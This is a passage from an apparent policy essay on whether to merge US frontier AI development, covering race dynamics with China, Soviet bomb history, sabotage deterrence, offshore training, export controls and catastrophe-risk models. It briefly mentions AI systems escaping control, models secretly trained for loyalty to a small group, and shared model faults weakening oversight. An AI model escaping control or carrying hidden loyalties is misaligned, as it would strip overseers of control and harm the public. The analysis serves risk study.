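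Consolidation might not make the Americans any faster. Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic, and it might come up with fewer new ideas than several competing companies. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan and cutting off TSMC's chips. And if the US government had justified the merger to the public as a way to beat China, it might face more political resistance to pausing at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

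A slower American project could calm Beijing, but only if Beijing could see that it was slower. Secrecy would make that difficult.

A rival already working at full speed couldn't respond to a merger by accelerating. China probably still has some room to accelerate, despite its shortage of chips, because its chips are divided among many companies. If four companies with equal shares pooled their chips, they could do a training run four times as large. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so this would equal about ten months of growth. The gain in capability would be less than ten months' worth, since part of each year's progress comes from better methods. China could also pool its chips only once. Forethought thinks China might be faster and more efficient at centralizing than the United States.

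Forethought calls the overall effect on the race unclear, because these effects pull in different directions and nobody has measured them. It tentatively expects a more intense race, but says it could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete or if the American merger goes unusually well.

Forethought's main objection to a merger is that it could concentrate power at home. Competing companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell good models to keep their customers. A single project would face neither pressure. The people in charge could keep the best systems for themselves, or secretly train them to be loyal to a small group, which might then seize control of the government. Congress could require outside checks and shared access, but a later government could drop those rules more easily than it could abolish competition.

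How much weight this objection deserves depends on how serious the other dangers are. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher could agree that concentrated power is dangerous and still support a merger, but only if they believed it would reduce racing overall.

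### When is restraint the better choice?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing, or acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, harms even the state that wins. They begin with the view they oppose, that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Two states would both be better off if neither raced than if both did, but each gains by racing whatever the other does.

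They then lower two of the payoffs. They lower the value of a race between the two states because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. They lower the value of racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage, especially if the loser can steal its models.

| What the states do | Payoffs in the view they oppose | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
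| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. With the revised payoffs, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and is still the better choice if the rival races. So their case also depends on the claim that a state's choice influences its rival's.

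If racing is certain to make the rival race too, racing is worth 1. Restraint is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above one-third. With the original payoffs, that chance would have to be above two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but the comparison shows that the case for restraint depends heavily on whether rivals respond to each other.

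A merger doesn't count as racing under this definition, since a merged project could put safety first. But its effect on the rival would depend on what the rival thought the merger was for.

### What the Soviet Union did about the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the best historical parallel to a single national AI project. The United States, working with Britain and Canada, gathered scarce scientists and materials in one secret program, and the Soviet Union, its future rival, knew about the program for years.

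Soviet physicists were doing advanced nuclear research until Germany invaded in June 1941. In September a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, writes that Stalin let research restart a year later to find out whether a bomb was feasible.

According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch of the American bomb and reported when the Americans planned to test it. Soviet leaders still felt no urgency. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the Americans were trying to trick the Soviet Union into wasting money.

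Soviet leaders changed their minds within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a special committee under Beria to build a bomb. The edict gave the committee its own budget, barred outsiders from interfering with the work or asking about it without permission, and ordered Beria to organize more spying on foreign atomic research. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like." In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb.

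The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after the edict. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that the Soviets could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying saved them two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists also cites estimates that it saved about two years. Without spies, the crash program might have taken six or seven years instead of four.

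Most American experts had expected the monopoly to last longer. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. In late 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates ranging from five to 20 years. In September 1948, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Groves knew more secrets than almost anyone, including that an organization he controlled held 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The uranium shortage and their ruined industry did slow the Soviets considerably, but Groves underestimated how much Stalin could force the country to sacrifice for the bomb.

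A government that relies on a rival's shortage of chips could make the same mistake. The comparison isn't exact, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, whereas advanced chips require machines that very few companies can make. Still, a shortage matters less to a project that has first claim on everything the country has.

The Soviet case only partly supports the idea that consolidation speeds up rivals. Moscow knew a lot about the Manhattan Project, but only the bomb itself provoked a Soviet crash program. The war with Germany explains much of the delay, but it ended in May 1945, and Stalin still waited until after Hiroshima.

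The case also gives little reason to hope that openness would calm a rival. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had kept him informed, because he objected to their monopoly. Fuchs had told Moscow how weak that monopoly was. The Americans had only nine bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union, yet Stalin kept up the pressure on his scientists.

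Holloway notes that this pressure for quick results damaged the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health and safety. A follower that rushed to build superintelligence with as little care could endanger everyone. The Soviet test in turn frightened the Americans, and five months later President Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb.

Chinese companies already build models only months behind the best American ones, so China can learn what AI can do without waiting for an equivalent of Hiroshima. It could therefore respond sooner than Stalin did. But a dramatic demonstration, such as an American system disabling a well-defended military network, might alarm Beijing far more than news of a merger.

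### What Chinese policy shows

American chip controls are an imperfect test of how China responds to pressure. The controls withhold technology from China, while a merger would concentrate it in the United States, but both could look like attempts to keep China behind.

Chinese state spending on chips rose after the October 2022 controls, but it had been rising before. The national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The amount raised grew by just under 50 percent from the first round to the second and by nearly 70 percent from the second to the third. Even the 2019 figure doesn't show what China would have done without pressure, because the United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei.

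China's ambitions in AI are also older than the controls. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. American policy probably gave Beijing another reason to fund that goal.

The clearest change has been China's stronger push to do without American suppliers. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other important technologies. Beijing has also tried to steer companies away from Nvidia's H20, and Meituan used Chinese hardware to train LongCat 2.0. These steps would make China harder to slow down later, but they don't show that its leaders have ordered a rush to AGI.

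Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think either country was in such a race in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. They cite a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh looked at China's public statements, investment and concentration of resources and found no support for the claim that it was racing to AGI.

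Much of what China has done since then fits that view. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, not for how capable it should become. A national AI investment fund created that January had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even Kimi K3 was open-weight, which would be a strange choice for a government trying to keep a decisive advantage to itself.

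But some Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. DeepSeek has long named AGI as a goal, and Alibaba called it the company's main objective in February 2025, the same month it announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. Public plans and budgets are also weak evidence about secret programs. The best reading is that several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the state mainly wants widespread use of AI and independence from foreign technology.

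If that is right, an American merger could do more harm than it would against a rival already committed to a race. Beijing could still pool its companies' chips, close its models and make AGI a national priority, but it couldn't quickly make up for the American advantage in hardware. China would therefore probably get one large gain from pooling, followed by slower gains as its chip industry grew.

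American statements in 2026 have made it harder to see American consolidation as peaceful. Chinese officials would probably remember NSPM-11's promise of "technical overmatch" if Washington later announced a merger in the name of safety.

### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

A rival doesn't have to speed up if it can slow the leader down. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Major powers would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give one state control over the others. They could begin with cyberattacks and go as far as destroying data centers. The threat is supposed to stop anyone from starting such a project.

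*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this the "Threat of Sabotage" and suggests that it could arise by default. The paper adds that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. A state might misjudge how dangerous a rival's system was, or fail to find it. Sabotage might also fail, or provoke a terrible response. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said a sufficiently damaging cyberattack could lead to nuclear retaliation.

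Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't require anyone to survive a first strike or identify the saboteur. They also propose a red line, the point at which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. But AI is gradually taking over research at the leading companies, so governments could disagree about when a company had crossed the line.

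RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues also objected that a state that abandons its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still force the state to spend money on protection and could steer it away from the riskiest methods. Their answer is a reasonable argument that threats could slow a race, but not that they could prevent one.

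Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. In that case, there is a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. If it did, there is a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

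0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes this 25 percent as the chance of a delay of six months or more. By the essay's definitions, though, such a delay requires only the first two steps, which have a combined chance of 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States would also give way. These are personal estimates, but even 25 percent is too high for anyone planning a merger to ignore.

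A merged project would be a more obvious target than several companies, and its existence could help convince China that the danger was real. It would probably also have stronger defenses. Delaney, however, suggests that people who want MAIM to work should build data centers in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and interfere without firing missiles. But a regime that wants to keep its model weights from China needs that level of security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, and a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

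States with weak AI programs could be more dangerous in this respect than China because they have less hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like Russia might choose preventive war if it could not disrupt the leader's project or steal its best models.

The members of a consolidation regime might themselves attack developers outside it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that in 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center outside it. Such a threat could deter some outside developers, but it would give others a reason to hide.

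The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and didn't attack the Soviet program. Israel did bomb Syria's secret reactor in 2007, but Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking American or Chinese data centers would be much riskier, which may be the best reason to expect hacking and covert sabotage before missile strikes.

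Some researchers at RAND want to make such attacks less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, and greater resilience, instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This includes making the American AI industry more resilient. A merger could make the industry less resilient if it put most of the country's frontier research in a few places, where one successful attack could stop it.

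## Does restriction at home push development abroad or underground?

When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, much of it moved abroad within months and much of the rest apparently continued in secret. Frontier AI developers would find it harder to move or hide, because they need scarcer chips and larger teams. But an AI company can rent computing power abroad without moving, as Chinese companies have done to get around American chip controls. In late 2026 the United States restricted this practice, while China proposed rules to keep important AI technology from leaving the country.

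### Displacement and total activity

Displacement is the share of suppressed activity that reappears elsewhere, and it is easily confused with the change in total activity. Suppose all 100 of the world's mining sites are in one country, which bans them. Twenty continue in secret and 80 close, but the owners reopen 40 of the closed sites abroad. Displacement is 50 percent, and the world total falls from 100 sites to 60. Now suppose other people open 40 foreign sites for unrelated reasons. The total returns to 100, but displacement is still 50 percent and the world has 40 fewer sites than it would have had without the ban.

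### What happened to Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess at the solution to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to solve it earns new coins. Analysts measure the network's computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second. China had about half of the network's computing power before the ban, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

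China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the computing power used for mining worldwide fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June, then recovered to 194 EH/s by 21 December, almost the level before the ban. That implies a fall of about 70 percent, whereas Verdict reports a fall of up to 40 percent, probably because its figure is averaged over a longer period. Analysts estimate the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, which depends partly on luck, so a single day's figure can be far off.

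The center estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses recorded by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the winnings. The table gives monthly figures in EH/s, with totals calculated from the center's country figures and shares. The first row assumes that China had exactly half.

| Month | China | Rest of the world | Total | China's share |
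|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | about 75 | about 75 | 149 | about 50% |
| August 2021 | 0 | 120.7 | 120.7 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 30.5 | 106.2 | 136.7 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 39.6 | 148.0 | 187.6 | 21.1% |

China's recorded mining disappeared in July and August, then returned in September. The center doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many never stopped mining, and at first used virtual private networks or similar services to make their machines appear to be abroad.

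The table supports this explanation. Recorded mining outside China fell by almost 15 EH/s between August and September, even though the world total rose. Miners abroad had no obvious reason to switch off, so roughly that much of the mining recorded abroad in August was probably in China.

The location data also place 5 percent of recorded mining in Germany and Ireland combined, though the center knew of no significant mining in either country. The center thinks such errors matter only moderately in normal times, because the delay from sending data through a distant server reduces a miner's income. If the January 2022 figure is right, secret mining in China was a little over half as large as open mining there had been a year earlier. The miners hid by using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

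It is harder to say how much mining moved abroad, because the industry was growing anyway. American mining rose from 16 EH/s in January 2021 to 26 in June and 71 in January 2022. Had the growth of early 2021 continued, it would have reached about 41 by then if it added the same capacity each month, or about 53 if it grew by the same percentage each month. The United States therefore gained 18 to 30 EH/s more than its earlier growth would suggest, while China lost about 35.

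Displacement was therefore probably at least half, even before counting other countries, though this is a rough estimate. Chinese mining may have grown between January and the ban, which would make the loss larger and displacement smaller. Some of the American gain may also have come from new machines that would otherwise have gone to China, which would count as displacement even though nobody moved them.

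Moving didn't always work out well for miners. Kazakhstan had 18 percent of recorded mining in August 2021, but power cuts and an internet shutdown that winter forced miners to suspend work. The government then raised their taxes and began cracking down on unregistered miners. The center also cites research suggesting that the Chinese ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. Even when total activity falls, displacement can therefore leave the world worse off if what remains moves somewhere with dirtier power or, for AI, weaker safety rules.

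### What carries over to frontier AI

China's cryptocurrency mining ban shows that owners of expensive computers may move them to a country that will accept them rather than leave them idle. It also shows that many small sites can stay hidden even when a powerful government wants to close them. An illicit AI developer with modest ambitions could copy the miners' methods.

But mining is unusually easy to move. Each machine works almost independently, so a miner with ten machines earns about a thousandth as much as one with 10,000. A thousandth of a frontier cluster, however, would take centuries to train a model that the whole cluster could train in months. Distributed training lets machines at different sites work together, but a developer still needs about as many of them as a frontier cluster has.

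Mining also needs little skilled labor, and miners could buy or ship their machines without a foreign government's permission. A frontier developer would need to persuade hundreds of key staff to move and find a host with enough spare electricity. The governments that control the chip supply could also deny it chips.

The rewards for continuing also differ. Bitcoin pays out about the same number of coins each day however many machines are running, so every Chinese miner who stopped increased the income of those who continued. An AI company may gain customers when a ban elsewhere stops its competitors, but that gain isn't automatic. For all these reasons, a ban on frontier training in one country would probably displace less of it, and more slowly, than China's ban displaced mining. The main exception would be a company that already had staff and data centers abroad.

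### Training abroad without leaving home

In one respect, AI development is easier to move abroad than mining. A company can send its training data to a foreign data center and bring home the finished weights without moving its researchers.

Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. Reuters' *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* adds that Chinese companies leased data centers owned and run by non-Chinese companies.

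Chinese tech companies' offshore training rose steadily after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. A Singapore data center operator quoted in OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* called it "all legally compliant". American rules restricted where the chips could be sent, and these chips had not been sent to China.

A June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, described in CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centers and used restricted chips there.

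Chinese companies still had reason to train abroad after the United States agreed to let China buy better chips. After Washington agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. Asia Times reports that, according to industry experts, the companies could still easily use Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia by renting computing power or installing their own servers.

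Chinese companies are also building a more permanent presence in the region. CSET's *Chinese AI Investment and Commercial Activity in Southeast Asia* found that subsidiaries, regional offices, laboratories and data centers were the most common kind of AI-related link there. By August 2026, Chinese cloud companies and data center operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

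A restriction on computing in one country moved the computing elsewhere, but the developer stayed. If the United States limited training runs on its own territory, an American company could likewise keep its researchers in California and train its models in Malaysia, unless the law covered what the company did everywhere.

### When the company itself moves

The best-documented recent case of a company moving abroad is Manus, a Chinese startup whose AI agent attracted wide attention in early 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world") (荣, 2026) reports that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that the American company Meta announced in December that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August,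 Manus announced that it had ended the deal and was independent again.

Critics at Fudan University called this sort of move "bathing-style" expansion, in which a company washes off its Chinese origins before selling itself to foreigners. Manus could move quickly because its product relied on other companies' models, so it had no frontier cluster to replace. It took its most important people, as a frontier developer would also have to do. But moving abroad did not put Manus beyond China's reach, because China could still block the sale.

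These cases are weak evidence about how companies would react to AI safety rules. The training in Southeast Asia was a response to trade controls, and the dispute over Manus was about foreign ownership of Chinese technology. Existing safety rules also give companies less reason to move. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, for example, apply to companies that enter the European market, wherever their researchers work. A ban on frontier development would give companies a stronger reason to move, because leaving might be the only way to continue their work.

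### American limits on remote computing

The United States first tried to control where AI computing took place worldwide through the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. As *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) explains, the framework let companies put advanced chips freely in 18 trusted countries and effectively banned the chips from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country was limited to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, with exceptions for approved cloud companies.

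The AI Diffusion Framework would have required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States and to put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the trusted group. This would have made it hard to move a large share of frontier training abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

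China could still rent computing power through the cloud. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a bill to stop it from "simply renting what they can't buy", as one of them put it (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). The bill was mild, since it would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

In November the Commerce Department went further with a new rule, which its export control bureau said was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule and said China had exploited such loopholes for years.

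The BIS interim final rule on remote GPU access took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license or may face export restrictions. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally repeals most of the 2025 framework.

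"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the department's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s by the conversion Goujon and colleagues use. A cluster of that size could train a model like DeepSeek V4 in roughly five months. The rule therefore makes training at the largest scale much harder, but developers can still train useful models. A company can't avoid the threshold by dividing a bigger run among several sites, because data centers that operate as a unit count as a single data center.

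A Chinese company also can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary, because the rule covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A company might escape by moving its parent abroad, so the rule could make a move like Manus's more attractive. The rule came into force too recently for us to know how many companies will comply, leave or find other ways around it.

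The rule would do little to stop American developers from moving training abroad. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the new licenses for the five countries, though suppliers have to report the transactions. The exemption makes sense if the only aim is to keep chips from China. But if Washington restricted frontier training at home, American companies could easily train in those countries instead, so Washington would have to narrow or remove the exemption.

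### Chinese limits on technology leaving the country

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of China's competition with Washington. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say such updates are needed to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving the country.

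The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's most sensitive data and of some high-performance agents built for defense or critical infrastructure. It would require a license to export the core technology of any other model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least two trillion weights, or is among the world's ten most capable models.

Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion weights, according to 荣. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which covers the open versions of Kimi and Qwen but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The draft would do little to stop dangerous models from spreading, because a developer could still publish the weights. It is better suited to stopping a company from taking unpublished technology abroad or selling it to a foreign owner.

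The commerce ministry explained the details in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would require a license, but letting foreigners use it through a website or app would not. Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers abroad would get automatic licenses. Beijing is thus making it easy for Chinese developers to use computing power abroad as long as they remain Chinese, while Washington is trying to cut off the chips they need for it.

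Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. Exporting includes selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of the company that owns it to a foreigner. Separate rules on overseas investment, in force since July, give the government more say over companies that try to move.

People are harder to control than companies. The ministry's list of exports that need registration doesn't include researchers taking jobs abroad, though the ministry can add other cases. MIRI's proposed research ban would apply to citizens of member states even when they are abroad, but a country outside the agreement might still protect a researcher whose expertise it wanted.

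## How much of the risk reduction do outside developers undo?

In the simplest model, outside developers undo a share of consolidation's benefit equal to the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. That share could be a few percent if a regime leaves out only covert programs and illicit groups, or well over half if it leaves out a reckless rival state. Consolidation could raise the total risk if it made outsiders much less careful.

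### A model of several attempts

Suppose that a developer has a probability q of building a system capable enough for a critical attempt, and that the attempt then has a probability p of ending in catastrophe. The developer's overall chance of causing a catastrophe is qp. If failures are independent, so that one makes another no more or less likely, the total risk from n developers is

1 − (1 − q₁p₁) × (1 − q₂p₂) × … × (1 − qₙpₙ)

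because the world escapes only if every developer avoids disaster.

Let A be the chance that all inside developers avoid disaster without consolidation, B the same chance with it, and S the chance that all outsiders avoid disaster. Consolidation lowers the total risk from 1 − AS to 1 − BS, so its benefit is

(1 − AS) − (1 − BS) = (B − A) × S

With no outsiders, the benefit would be B − A. Outsiders shrink it by the factor S.

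In this example with invented numbers, five companies in one country are certain to reach critical capability (q = 1), and each has a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically. They merge into one project with the same 10 percent chance. Two outside developers each have a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (qp = 0.12).

| Case | Risk without the merger | Risk with the merger | Gain in percentage points |
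|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | 41.0% | 10.0% | 31.0 |
| Two outsiders at 12% each | 54.3% | 30.3% | 24.0 |
| The merger raises each outsider to 25% | 54.3% | 49.4% | 4.9 |
| The merger raises each outsider to 28.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 0 |

The chance that both outsiders avoid disaster is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77 percent. The merger therefore keeps about 77 percent of its benefit if the outsiders don't react to it, but loses most of that benefit if it frightens them into rushing.

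Halving the merged project's chance of failure to 5 percent would increase the risk reduction from merging only from 24.0 to 27.8 percentage points, because most of the remaining risk comes from outsiders. Even if the merged project were considerably more likely to fail than each company it replaced, merging would be safer than five separate attempts unless the project's chance of failure exceeded 41 percent.

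### When developers share the same faults

Developers use similar methods, so their failures may not be independent. In the extreme case, a single shared cause makes either all of their systems fail or none. If the chance of that failure is 10 percent, the total risk is 10 percent whether there is one developer or seven, so outside developers add no risk and a merger removes none.

Some evidence suggests that AI models share faults. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for chance agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents built on a few similar models may share security weaknesses and ways of failing. Distillation and open weights could also spread faults from one developer to another. But wrong answers on a test are very different from a system escaping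 control, so this evidence doesn't show how closely catastrophic failures would be linked.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a formula for partly shared errors that also works for developers. Each developer gets a score

Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where W is luck that all developers share, such as how hard AI turns out to be to control, and ε is the developer's own luck. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer fails if its score falls below a cutoff, set so that its overall chance of failure is still 10 or 12 percent. The number ρ runs from 0, for independent failures, to 1, for entirely shared luck.

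The table applies this to the same merger, assuming that the outsiders are certain to reach critical capability and don't react.

| ρ | Gain with no outsiders | Gain with two outsiders | Share of the gain undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 points | 24.0 points | 23% |
| 0.5 | 19.2 points | 11.6 points | 39% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No gain to undo |

If developers' luck is partly shared, the total risk is smaller, but the merger is also less useful, and outsiders undo a larger share of its remaining benefit. The merger helps when one of the original companies would have failed but the merged project does not. With shared luck, an outsider tends to fail in those same cases anyway.

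Developers may also behave differently when their technologies are similar. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies become more likely to release AI too early as their technologies become more alike, and that companies may wait in order to learn from a rival's experiments.

### What a lead is worth

The basic model doesn't include the lag between the leader and an outsider. An outsider that makes a critical attempt two years after the leader is as dangerous as one that makes it soon after, unless something changes in the meantime.

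A successful leader might change something. It could share its safety methods, use its AI to defend everyone, or persuade or force others to stop. Suppose it needs some unknown time to do this, with every length from 0 to 24 months equally likely. An outsider whose lag is L months arrives too early with probability

1 − L/24

An outside developer that lags by seven months, the average Epoch AI measured for Chinese models, has a 71 percent chance of arriving too early. In the example above, that lag reduces the total risk after the merger from 30.3 percent to 24.4 percent. With a 14-month lag, the chance of arriving too early is 42 percent and the total risk is 18.5 percent. Anthropic thinks stricter action on chips and distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which would reduce the chance of arriving too early to 50 percent at 12 months and zero at 24.

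The 24-month limit is an assumption, and the leader might never be able to make others safe. If it could, it might also protect the slower companies in its own country, which would weaken the case for merging them.

A lead can last longer than its length suggests if the leader pauses. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns less as the gap closes, so it slows down just as it is about to catch up. If u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops, then

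catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead allows a six-month pause. If learning supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the same lead allows a pause of about 12 months. Nobody has measured u. Gan takes the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project's judgment and works backward to the share of progress that comes from learning.

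Gan then simulates the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through it and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from an AI Futures Project example. With no foreign rival, the best common rule for the leader's companies would slow research drastically and cut the risk to 6 percent. But a follower six months behind would overtake them after about 14 months.

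The next table shows what happens when that follower races. The first three number columns assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. The last one assumes that both countries continue to the finish. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Leader's policy | Risk from leader | Risk from follower | Total | Total if both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
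| Full-speed race | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 2.5% of computing power for research | 24% | 33% | 57% | 83% |
| 5% for research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

The second row shows the best the leader can do by slowing down without spending more on safety or losing its lead. Slowing down makes the leader much safer, but it also gives the follower more time to cause a disaster before the leader finishes.

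The monthly limit on risk shows how a sensible domestic rule can backfire. If we ignore the follower, the limit lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent. But it slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up at high capability. As a result, total risk rises from 80 to 97 percent.

The best policy also depends on whether the leader, once it finishes, can end the danger from the follower. A 12-month pause is the safest of these options if it can, but nearly as bad as racing if it can't. These percentages describe a pessimistic scenario and aren't forecasts. The change in ranking is more informative, because it shows that a government can't choose well between pausing and slowing down without a view on what its lead would let it do.

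### Why competition makes each attempt riskier

The basic model also treats p as fixed, although competition may change how careful developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins and builds the only AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, so e measures how much a team dislikes another team winning.

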